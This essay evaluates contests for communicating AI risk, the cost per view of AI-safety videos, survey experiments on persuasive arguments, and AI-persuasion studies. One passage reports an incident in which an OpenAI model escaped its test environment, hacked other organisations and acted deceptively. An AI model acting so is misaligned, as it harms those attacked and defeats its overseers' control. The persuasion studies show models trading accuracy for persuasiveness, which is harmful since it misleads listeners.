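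Accuracy was no longer a separate criterion. Entrants had to show that they understood the essay, and Keep The Future Human's rules advised them to set aside two or three hours to read it. Aguirre, who wrote the essay and was one of the judges, could easily tell when somebody had misread him, but this tested faithfulness to the essay, not whether the essay was right. If he had made a mistake, an entrant who repeated it clearly would not have been marked down, and he was the judge least likely to notice. The contest's goals included motivating action to further the essay's ideas, so a thoughtful work that disagreed with him had little chance of winning.

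The 20-minute limit may have been a response to the previous year's complaints about length. *Writing Doom* runs for 27 minutes and would have exceeded it.

FLI also judged each entry together with its title, description, thumbnail image and plan for reaching an audience. It warned entrants that a broad audience is much harder to reach than a specific one. This was good advice that the 2022 contests had not given, and it could help, say, a comics artist who already has readers among nurses. But the judges had to judge reach from the plan alone, because entrants had to keep their work offline until the 48 hours before the results, and no entry had an audience by the time the judges chose.

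The $30 vouchers for bringing in other entrants rewarded quantity at a time when software could write a story or draw a comic in minutes. FLI paid them only for a "sincere submission", and presumably decided for itself what was sincere. Entrants also rated their use of AI from 0 (not even a spellchecker) to 10 (everything generated by AI) and described it in a sentence. The rules did not penalize a high rating or ask entrants to share the rating and description with their audience.

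Shepherd's film, made under the looser rule of 2024, shows why such a rating is hard to give. She generated the poster for the fictional series with AI, and asked the chatbot Claude for one word of praise a young character might use. It suggested "slay", and the actress agreed. Those uses are easy to declare, but Shepherd also asked chatbots to explain ideas she hadn't quite understood, and said she no longer noticed how often she did it. In an educational film, these explanations may matter more than the poster, because a chatbot's mistake could end up in the script.

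### When the work is a game

Games won three of the five grand prizes in 2025. In 2024, two games had received honourable mentions but none had won money. In *The Alignment Game*, by Radina Kraeva, the player is a government official in charge of AI policy in 2025 and 2026, and makes seven decisions on matters such as limits on computing power, the autonomy of AI systems, liability for harm, and cooperation between countries. Each decision changes the levels of AGI risk, public trust and international cooperation, and the game ends in one of six futures.

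The game's argument is in its rules. If each of the seven decisions offers at least two options, there are at least 128 ways to play, and the designer has to decide which of the six futures each one leads to. A player who limits computing power and sees the risk fall has learned what Kraeva expects such a limit to do. That may well be right, since companies need a lot of computing power to train large models. But nobody has measured how much a limit would reduce the risk, or whether it would push development into countries that ignore it, and the designer has to choose an answer anyway. An essayist can admit to not knowing, and a designer can do something similar by letting the same choice sometimes lead to different results, though players may find that frustrating.

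Liang complained about this kind of problem in *Ctrl+Cmd*. He could see that the scores went up and down but not why, so he doubted the link. A smoother game with equally arbitrary numbers might not have made him suspicious.

The other two games were a cooperative board game about containing an AGI and a simulation of running an AI company. The remaining grand prizes went to an animated film about the essay's four proposed measures and a short story about a frightened researcher at an AI lab.

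### The opposite brief

An earlier contest, run by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2022, asked for hopeful visions of the future. It offered prizes of up to $100,000 and drew 352 people in 44 countries. Entrants had to imagine the year 2045, at least five years after the arrival of AGI, with no major wars or other global catastrophes along the way. Each team wrote a timeline with two events and one statistic for every year from 2022, two accounts of a day in somebody's life, and answers to a set of questions.

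Here too the organisers fixed the conclusion in advance, so the 20 finalists are filtered evidence that AGI will go well, just as the 2024 winners are filtered evidence that it won't. The timeline was still useful, because a team that imagines poverty ending by 2040 has to write down what happened in 2039, and this may expose a gap that a single scene set in 2045 would hide.

Hopeful work can leave things out, just as alarming work does. In the forum post *Appendix to a Safe Path*, a finalist admitted doubts about their contest entry and discussed some of the worst risks, which had seemed irresponsible to raise in work meant for the public. People who read only the entry would have seen the plan without its author's doubts.

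By 2025 FLI was mixing the two approaches. Its suggestions for entries included a story about a person in 2050 looking back on how humanity came to flourish, and its possible special prizes included one for a positive vision of the future. Shepherd had also come to feel that stories about AI, including her own, could be so gloomy that they discouraged people. In her later film, *Seat at the Table*, a girl called Eva visits her father's AI company and meets its main system, which she pictures as a polite and very clever boy. Then the company's co-founder claims that the latest version is too dangerous to release, and Eva starts to question whether her father can control it. Shepherd wrote the film for people who know little about AI, and found that adding some wonder improved the script. Showing the system as a boy makes it easy to care about, but also encourages viewers to credit it with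 a child's feelings and loyalties, which is a bigger inaccuracy than the line about ChatGPT.

### What a view cost

FLI didn't publish viewing figures with the results in either year. It promised to feature one 2024 winner in each edition of its newsletter, which then had more than 43,000 subscribers (Future of Life Institute, *Illustrating Superintelligence*, 2024). Most subscribers had presumably signed up because they already cared about such risks, so they weren't the newcomers FLI hoped to reach.

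*Writing Doom* drew a much larger audience than the newsletter. Around September 2025, a commenter on the EA Forum post *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* said it had 507,000 views, and another said 400,000. The first commenter assumed that people watched a third of its 27 minutes on average, which gives about 4.6 million minutes of viewing, or 228 minutes for each dollar of the $20,000 prize. Michael Trazzi, a video-maker in the thread, reported that viewers watched on average about 40% of a good 12-minute video and 12% of his most popular podcasts. Those shares would give 274 and 82 minutes per dollar.

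The post, *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), was an attempt to compare such work across channels. Marcus Abramovitch, working with Austin Chen of the funding platform Manifund, collected costs and viewing times for channels that cover AI safety. He counted unpaid work at a market rate. A commenter then calculated views per dollar from his data. The table converts those results to dollars per thousand views and adds *Writing Doom*, using the figure of 507,000.

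| Work or channel | Approximate cost per 1,000 views |
|---|---|
| Trazzi's short clips on TikTok | $5 |
| AI in Context | $28 |
| AI Species | $29 |
| *Writing Doom*, counting its own prize | $39 |
| *Writing Doom*, counting all the 2024 prizes | $138 |
| Robert Miles | $143 |
| Rational Animations | $200 |

The videos here that come closest to commissioned work are from AI in Context, whose makers work for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and Rational Animations, which has received about $4.4 million in grants. By these figures, the contest did neither clearly better nor clearly worse than paying for videos in advance. The $39 figure makes the contest look too good, because FLI had to pay for the other prizes to find this film. The $138 figure leaves out everyone who saw the other winners, so it makes the contest look worse than it was.

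The costs also differ because FLI's leave out the unpaid work of more than 170 losing entrants, while Abramovitch's include unpaid time. If the 180 entries took an average of 40 hours each and the entrants' time was worth $25 an hour (both invented figures), their labour would be worth $180,000, or about $355 for every thousand views of the winning film.

The other rows are not very reliable either. Miles replied that he had received about $300,000 in grants, not the $1 million Abramovitch had estimated as his total costs, and that the data left out his popular videos on another channel, Computerphile. He thought the estimate understated his value for money by a factor of at least 12. Trazzi wrote that the viewing time for his TikTok clips was too low by a factor of ten. AI in Context owed its position to a single very successful video, which cost about $126,000, and one of its staff expected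 later videos to do less well. *Writing Doom* is also an unusually successful case, since commenters brought it up because so many people had watched it.

Mox, a venue in San Francisco, offered video-makers a fellowship instead of a prize or commission. *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* announced three months of paid, full-time work for twenty people, and claimed that spending on such videos bought about 120 minutes of viewing per dollar. Unlike Shepherd, fellows would not have to risk their own savings, but the funder would have to pick them before seeing the work.

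### What a view measures

Because some minutes of attention are worth more than others, Abramovitch multiplied viewing time by three ratings: how influential the audience is, how well the message gets across compared with an average Robert Miles video, and how closely the message matches what the funder wants to say. The last rating runs from −1, for the opposite message, to 1. None of the ratings measures whether the message is true, so a film could get the top score on the last one for spreading a false idea that the funder shared. Another commenter had already started a similar spreadsheet with accuracy as one of its criteria.

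With or without the ratings, viewing time can't show what anyone understood. YouTube records the same 27 minutes for everyone who watches *Writing Doom* once to the end. One viewer might afterwards be able to explain why an AI could behave well only until it was strong enough not to, and point out that the chess comparison assumes a conflict, while another might remember only some funny writers and a feeling of dread. Martin Percy, who makes interactive training videos, objected that Abramovitch had measured cost per view and not effectiveness, since YouTube offers no data on whether viewers understood anything or changed their minds.

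Percy's remedy was to put questions into the video. At the start and end of his AI workshops, people rate how important the AI revolution is. About 10% compared it to the evolution of humans at the start, and about 40% did at the end. This shows that people's views changed, which is what a persuader wants to know, but it doesn't show whether they could explain why or whether the higher rating is correct. To test understanding, he would have to ask something with a right answer, such as which step of the argument a given objection applies to.

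Counting what viewers do afterwards has a similar limit, because it doesn't show whether they followed an argument or acted because a presenter they like kept telling them to. A channel called Siliconversations made a video urging people to write to their political representatives, and a commenter credited it with about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views. One email for every 40 views is an impressive rate. FLI's 2025 contest asked for this sort of action.

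Shepherd has said that it is always hard to tell what effect a film is having, especially on people who know little about AI, and that anecdotes about viewers' reactions to *Writing Doom* helped her a great deal. When she released *Seat at the Table*, she asked people to show it to someone they wished understood the subject better and to report back.

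## Which arguments about AI risk change people's minds?

Testing whether a film or an essay changed people's minds requires asking them what they think and, ideally, comparing their answers with those of similar people who saw something else. Campaigners and researchers have tested scripts, headlines, readings and talks about AI risk this way, but not the winning contest entries, so contest judges have to reason from the results for similar material.

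### Warnings, an incident and jobs

In July 2026, the messaging firm Engagious played a script about AI risk to focus groups, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). The firm used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment, hacked other organisations and acted deceptively. The firm reported that this had a sizable persuasive effect. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

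Engagious gave no scores or sample sizes. In August it also added an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it called AI dehumanizing instead of saying that it makes people dumber. Any of the August changes could have helped. The firm also tested an optimistic script but reported that it contained many weak arguments, such as the claim that AI would be an infinitely patient tutor for children, so a stronger optimistic script might have done better.

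The Hugging Face story is a better argument than a chief executive's warning because listeners can check what happened. Contest entrants in 2022 didn't have it and had to use weaker examples, such as a program that paused a game of Tetris. The story supports the claim that an AI system can get past its developers' restrictions and do harm. But it doesn't show that a system could wipe out humanity or take permanent control, so listeners who conclude that science fiction has come true go beyond the evidence.

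The focus groups supported the six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These policies included compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch". An organisation that only wants those policies may not need to persuade people that AI could cause extinction.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which of 18 messages, three on each of six themes, would make them most likely to do something such as sign a petition. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four random messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

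This method produces a ranking, so someone who finds all 18 messages alarming can give the same answers as someone who finds them all silly. With only three messages per theme, one low-scoring message can also greatly lower a theme's average. This happened to mental health, because of a message about an AI therapist who made someone doubt what was real. And people may be wrong about what would make them act. In focus groups, participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own jobs with politics.

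Trippenbach and colleagues, who work in advocacy and campaigning, think messages about existential risk fail partly because people avoid thinking about death. They did not test that explanation in their survey, and messages about weapons of mass destruction, which presumably also bring death to mind, did better. A contest about existential risk can't take their advice without changing the subject, because evidence that AI will take people's jobs doesn't support the claim that people will lose control of it.

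### Headlines about extinction

In a much larger experiment, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online studies, run in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and the rest in Britain. Different groups saw five headlines, with opening lines, about existential risk, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

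The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The third study also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points. That rise is about half as large relative to the width of the scale, and it was not statistically significant after correction for testing many hypotheses. A judge who reads that an argument "moved people by 0.3 points" therefore needs to know the scale.

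People did not become consistently less worried about present harms. In the first study, headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause these harms by 0.18 points. In the second, people rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale, but this result was just short of significance after correction and did not recur in the third study.

These results weaken the objection that contests about extinction distract the public from present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI systems as human, notes that the results don't show whether the topic draws funding and regulators' attention away from those harms. Ministers with limited time have to choose which problem to work on, even if survey respondents can worry about both.

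The wording of the main question also makes the 0.28 hard to interpret. Hoes and Gilardi asked people how likely they thought AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" the harm. Someone may believe AI could cause extinction and still think it very unlikely to do so. The researchers noticed the problem and asked about likelihood and impact separately in later studies.

### How many people changed their answers?

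We can't tell from an average shift of 0.28 points how many people gave a different answer because of the headlines. Even if random assignment made the groups alike, so that the headlines caused the whole shift, the number of people depends on how far they moved and whether some moved down. The table shows three possibilities.

| Assumption about those who changed | Moved up | Moved down | Changed in total |
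|---|---|---|---|
| All went up one point | 28% | 0% | 28% |
| All went up two points | 14% | 0% | 14% |
| All moved one point, five going up for each one going down | 35% | 7% | 42% |

A campaigner may care more about how many people end up concerned. Suppose that without the headlines 15% of people would answer 1, 25% would answer 2, 30% would answer 3, 20% would answer 4 and 10% would answer 5. These percentages are invented. If the headlines move 28% of people up one point, and everyone from 1 to 4 is equally likely to move, about 9% of the whole group goes from 3 to 4. This raises the share answering 4 or 5 from 30% to 39%.

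An experiment that questions each person only once can't show which row of the table is right. Questioning people both before and after they see the material solves this, but makes it easier for them to guess what the researcher hopes to find.

### Before and after

In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from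 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change.

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

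The less people knew about the subject, the more their views shifted. Well-informed people may have already heard the arguments and taken them into account. They may also have been better at spotting weaknesses, in which case a contest that measured success on newcomers could reward weak arguments. It is unclear from the survey which explanation is right, and the result for experts is based on only two people.

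Confidence also rose, most of all among people who had heard little about AI risk before. Kestin and Soares saw this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs, but an hour with a good speaker could make newcomers more confident whether or not the speaker was right.

The study had no control group, and Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 40 people who took the first survey did not take the second. If some of them left because they were unimpressed, the true average shift was smaller. Kestin and Soares also acknowledge that people may have felt social pressure to report higher estimates after the talk, even though the survey was anonymous.

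An earlier study used the same design with ordinary media. Alexia Georgiadis, working for the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce such risks, showed ten items to 500 American and Dutch people, 50 for each item. They included a CNN segment, a *Washington Post* column and a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) reports that the average estimate of the chance of AI causing extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Participants also counted as more aware if they added AI to their list of possible causes of extinction or moved it up the list. By that measure, the items raised awareness in 26% to 64% of participants. Some increase was to be expected, since they had watched or read something about AI minutes earlier.

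The CNN segment seemed especially effective, and commenters disagreed about why. One credited Stephen Hawking's reputation as a genius. Another pointed out that an article mostly about Hawking had not been especially effective, and that most of the CNN segment was an interview with the film-maker James Barrat, who speaks very well. The items differed in length, outlet, speaker and argument, so the study can't show which of these mattered. A later study from the Observatory, *AI X-risk in the news*, found that an item from *The Economist* raised the median level of concern by more than 2.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale. It suggested that trust in the source might explain this, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the source either.

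Noah Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, gave 100 people, including 20 friends and relatives, one of four short texts about the dangers of AI, then asked how it had affected their concern about catastrophic risks. Of these, 79% said they were more concerned. Asking this directly invites a demand effect, in which participants work out which answer the researcher wants and give it. Participants could easily guess the answer here because they had just read about the dangers of AI.

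Wilson found no significant difference between the four texts. He reported an effect size of 0.228 and took it to mean that the readings had a moderate impact on concern. But that statistic, Cohen's *f*, measures how much the four groups differed from one another. It would have been zero if all four texts had raised concern by a large but equal amount, or if none had any effect. To measure the impact of reading the texts, he needed a group that read something else.

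### How long does it last?

In most of these studies, researchers questioned people right after they read, watched or listened to the material, and did not follow up. Otto mentions previous research in which about half of such effects tended to persist, but the Observatory did not check whether its own effect lasted. If half of its 6.8-point rise disappeared, the lasting effect would be 3.4 points, and part of that might still be a demand effect. A contest judge would want to know which entries people still remember after a month, since people could forget a vivid slogan and a careful explanation at quite different rates.

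The Existential Risk Observatory has also tracked awareness without showing people anything first. Since December 2022 it has asked Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a hundred years, and it counts those who mention AI, robots or computers as aware. Its *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* describes this method, and its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives a newer figure. Because the question doesn't mention AI, respondents must think of it themselves and have little reason to say what they think the researcher wants to hear. But someone can list AI third and still think all three events nearly impossible. The survey also can't show what caused a rise. The newer post suggests that faster progress in AI and a summer of incidents with rogue systems may be responsible, rather than any particular film or essay.

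### An argument about music

The most awkward result for contests comes from *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a poll that its organisers called "small and scrappy". The research group AI Impacts wrote ten short arguments for AI existential risk and in 2024 showed people one each, asking for their estimate of the risk before and after. It also wrote a control, which had the same introduction to an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but then said only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production.

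In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates of AI risk, 15% lowered them and 65% did not change them. The ten real arguments raised estimates by about 1.3 percentage points on average. The argument about music was the third worst at raising estimates, but people rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. At least some respondents were evidently not judging whether the text supported its conclusion.

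The changes in people's estimates may be mostly noise. If the percentages cover all 500 people, about 100 raised their estimates and 75 lowered them. If each of those 175 people had chosen the direction by tossing a coin, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time. The comparison between arguments is even weaker, because each argument had only about 45 readers, of whom perhaps 16 changed their answers. People also changed their estimates more often with a slider than with buttons or a text box, probably because it is hard to put a slider back in exactly the same place.

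An early round was even smaller, with 40 people, but it bears more directly on the difference between persuading and explaining. Counterarguments appeared under each argument, and three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them, often while saying the argument was fairly compelling. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. If this result is right, an explainer that includes the best objections will often score lower than a one-sided version on any measure of persuasion. One reader suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, which might cancel the effect and leave people better informed.

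The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, although people who campaign on AI risk use it constantly. Participants read that experts gave a substantial probability to human extinction, "e.g. 5%". A commenter noticed that many participants had started higher than that, since the average starting estimate was 24% and the median was 11%. Someone who then drops from 24% to 5% has understood the argument and responded sensibly, but this counts in the poll as a failure to persuade because the poll measures only the direction of change.

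### The same sentence in different rooms

Responses to the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk give a rough idea of how much audiences differ. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the Harvard audience agreed with the statement. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 poll in which 70% of American voters agreed, and a 2024 survey in which only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes research in which 59% of respondents agreed and 26% disagreed. The surveys took place at different times, so events between them may explain some of the variation.

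Rethink Priorities found that the most common reason people gave for disagreeing was that other problems, especially climate change, mattered more. An argument that raises their estimate of the danger from AI doesn't necessarily answer this objection, because someone can think extinction from AI is quite possible and still want governments to deal with climate change first.

Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, studied machine-learning researchers, one of the three audiences for the 2022 competition. They asked 28 researchers who had published at leading conferences to read or watch introductions to AI safety and rate how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The researchers preferred technical pieces by other machine-learning researchers. They rated Jacob Steinhardt's blog series *More Is Different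 for AI* highest and essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, which effective altruists admired, near the bottom. They disliked philosophical approaches and speculation, and wanted empirical evidence.

Several commenters pointed out that readers can like an article without being convinced of AI risk by it. Steinhardt's series contains little about existential risk, so readers may have agreed with it because they had to accept very little. One commenter guessed that its readers would continue their careers unaffected, whereas people who watched a talk by Vael Gates, one of the two researchers, would at least learn the basic arguments. Another noted that an article on a different subject could have won.

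A later study, Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, 87 of whom continued past the reading stage. It randomly assigned each person a piece by Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a dramatic forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner or, as a baseline, a magazine article on AI that did not mention existential risk. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading, including "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Concern about AI risk rose slightly, but none of the readings had a clear effect. Participants found Russell's piece the most convincing.

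Field took the lack of movement as a sign that experts hold robust worldviews. That may be true, but the study was too small to show it. Equal groups would have had about 22 people each, and the standard deviation of the answers was about 1.2 points. A standard test comparing the groups' final answers would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about one point, which is more than three times the effect of the headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's first study. Including each person's earlier answers in the analysis would help, but probably not enough to detect an effect of 0.28.

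In the survey, people who knew the vocabulary of AI safety were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Many of the safety researchers in the sample also came from a single fellowship programme. Some sceptics had understood the reading and objected to its reasoning. One objected to extrapolating from a graph because trends can level off.

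### Months of argument between informed people

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to test what happens when people who know a subject well try to change one another's minds. The 169 participants included specialists in AI, nuclear war and other dangers, as well as superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events. The institute gave them incentives to forecast carefully, explain their reasons and persuade each other.

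The superforecasters and AI specialists exchanged a huge amount of writing but hardly converged. By the end, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%, while the median AI specialist put it at about 3%. No other risk in the tournament divided the two groups as much. Schukraft, in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, called the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview", and Open Philanthropy gave the institute a separate $75,000 prize for them.

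In a follow-up, the institute examined whether the two sides needed to engage more closely with each other's reasons. It had 22 people, some very concerned about AI and the others sceptical, look together for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. Neither group moved much towards the other. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. The answer to one of the best questions they found would close this gap by only about one percentage point out of twenty.

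The groups expected fairly similar things from AI in the next few years, so ignorance of recent progress doesn't explain their disagreement well. They differed more about the long run, and about how much evidence it should take to treat a claim as unusual as human extinction seriously. They were much closer on the broader question of whether humanity would suffer extinction or other severe harm in the next thousand years. The sceptics gave this a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%.

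A 25-word argument is unlikely to settle this sort of disagreement. It can introduce an idea to people who are new to it, which is roughly what happened with the newcomers at Harvard. But the tournament participants had already heard the idea, and needed a reason to change how they weigh evidence. Their stubbornness doesn't show which side was right, and nobody can score forecasts for 2100 yet.

### Would the judges have chosen the same winners?

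No organiser of the contests covered earlier has published a comparison of judges' scores with the entries' effects on their intended audience, although the Center for AI Safety planned audience tests in 2022. The closest evidence is about other insiders and is mixed.

The two people who wrote the arguments for AI Impacts thought some were weak, and those did roughly worst at raising estimates, but the writers were surprised that the argument from expert opinion came last. In Gates and Burns' study, two of the effective altruists' favourite pieces were among the least popular with machine-learning researchers. Even professionals can guess wrong, as Engagious did when it expected that starting with people's current worries would make catastrophic risks believable, and did not foresee that it would need an example of real harm.

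A commenter on Gates and Burns' post suggested a more direct check, asking people who communicate about AI safety to predict which materials would work before researchers tested them. Gates replied that this had mostly happened informally, and that the results were somewhat surprising but not very. Written predictions would have shown who was surprised and by which results.

Organisers could reasonably object that they can't afford to replace judges with surveys. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.1-point difference between two arguments' effects on a five-point scale, they would need about 2,260 people per argument, assuming the answers have a standard deviation of 1.2. Testing the 80 or so winners of the 2022 competition would therefore take about 180,000 people. Wilson paid about $1.57 for each person he recruited online, so the survey would cost roughly $284,000, or 14 times the prize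 fund.

Organisers could afford a less ambitious test that checks whether each of ten finalists has an effect as large as the 0.28 points in Hoes and Gilardi's first study. This would require about 290 people per finalist and another 290 in a control group, which would cost about $5,000 at Wilson's rate. The test would not rank the finalists reliably, and ministers would cost much more to recruit than people who take online surveys. But judges could use it to identify entries they admired that had little effect on ordinary readers.

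## Do arguments become less accurate as they become more persuasive?

The audience surveys measured how far people's opinions moved, but not whether the material that moved them was accurate. Some larger experiments have measured both. Their results apply only partly here, because none of them involved these contests and in most of them the persuader was an AI system arguing about something else. But such experiments let researchers have an AI system argue thousands of times, change one thing about how it argues, and measure how its accuracy changes.

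### More claims, and more false ones

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. An AI system with web access then scored 466,769 factual claims for accuracy, and on a sample its scores agreed well with those of professional fact checkers.

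The researchers tried eight sets of instructions, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. The instruction to supply facts and evidence was the most effective, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

In some of the conversations, they also used a program trained to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent only the one the program rated most persuasive. This is close to a contest judged on persuasiveness alone. On two open-source models, choosing replies this way made the conversations more persuasive and slightly less accurate.

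| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points | Effect on the share of claims that were accurate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the most persuasive of 12 or more drafts | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence | +2.3 (average for all models) | −16 |
| Training models to imitate earlier successful conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |

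Hackenburg and colleagues counted 22.1 factual claims per conversation for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, and 29.7% of those claims were inaccurate. The averages for all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16%. Someone talking to the most persuasive AI therefore heard about 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones, compared with 5 and 1 on average.

The false claims don't seem to have made the conversations more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, conversations with more false claims were not more persuasive once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims. The most likely explanation is that a model pushed to produce a lot of evidence runs short of good evidence and adds bad evidence. This is a milder problem than the one Wentworth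 feared in 2022, when he complained about arguments optimized to convince, but it still means that persuasive arguments can contain false claims.

A 25-word line can't fit 22 claims, so this mechanism can hardly affect one-liners, though it could affect an essay or a half-hour film. The study also tested 200-word written messages, the closest match to the paragraphs in the 2022 competition. These moved people by about 7 points, compared with about 10 for conversations, but the findings on accuracy come from the conversations. A one-liner is more likely to mislead by leaving out a premise or a hedge, which wouldn't show up in a count of false claims.

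### A tournament for persuaders

Several of the same researchers later compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They first held an online tournament in which 1,154 members of the public tried to change strangers' minds by text. The tournament had four rounds, and those who moved their listeners furthest advanced from each round to the next. Roughly the top tenth then joined the main study, with prizes of up to £1,000. Unlike the contests about AI risk, this one chose its winners by measuring their effect on an audience.

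The tournament's best performers moved people by 7.2 points, compared with 4.7 for randomly chosen members of the public. Some of that difference may reflect better pay and more practice. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points, or 9.7 after coaching that let them study the AI that had beaten them. The AI systems averaged 13.9 points.

The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write messages of about 50 words at human speed. It then made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37, and the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well for both humans and AI. The number of accurate claims was a worse predictor. Listeners were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or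 made things up.

If listeners respond equally to accurate and inaccurate claims, a contest that picks winners by audience tests gives entrants who check their facts no advantage over those who spend the time adding more claims. In the earlier illustration with invented numbers, this corresponds to a correlation of about zero between appeal and soundness. The audience tests that the Center for AI Safety planned in 2022 would have shown which arguments persuaded listeners, but they could not have replaced its fact checking.

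There is no evidence here that a machine writes better short lines than a skilled person, though it certainly writes them faster. In 2022, GPT-3 produced nine one-liners in the LessWrong thread, and somebody proposed giving it the competition's results as further examples. A commenter marked five of the nine with an "x" and rewrote the other four. One of the four had ended with AI surpassing human intelligence and taking over the world. In the new version, AI systems would "behave unpredictably". This made the line duller but easier to defend, and the new version would probably have scored lower in a contest judged on listeners' reactions.

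Any such contest would also reward an effect that mostly fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI systems' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### What arguing does to the person who argues

Another commenter in the 2022 thread saw a benefit in having people write the entries, because even those who didn't win would have condensed their own views. But writing for one side can also change those views.

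Debating competitions are a good place to study this because the organisers assign sides at random, so any difference in belief between the sides must come from the assignment. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. Debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes, and then estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true. For a motion regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, the statement was that more than 35% of Britons in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area, Europe's zone without border checks, had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. Debaters could win money for accurate estimates, so they had a reason not to just repeat their side's case.

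Before anyone had made a speech, debaters gave facts that suited their side a probability about 7 percentage points higher than their opponents did. They were also about 6 points more confident that their side would win the same debate in other rooms. The hour-long debate did not clearly bring the two sides' views closer, although debaters could list more of the other side's arguments afterwards. Most of the gap in factual beliefs was still there the next day. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. Among more experienced debaters, the gap in factual beliefs was about half as large, but they were just as overconfident about their side's chances.

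The researchers found that both sides persuaded themselves to a similar extent, so a gap of 7 points means each side moved only about 3.5 points. In a debate, the two sides shift in opposite directions, so the average belief among the debaters barely changes. But in a contest for one conclusion, every entrant shifts the same way, so the average shifts too.

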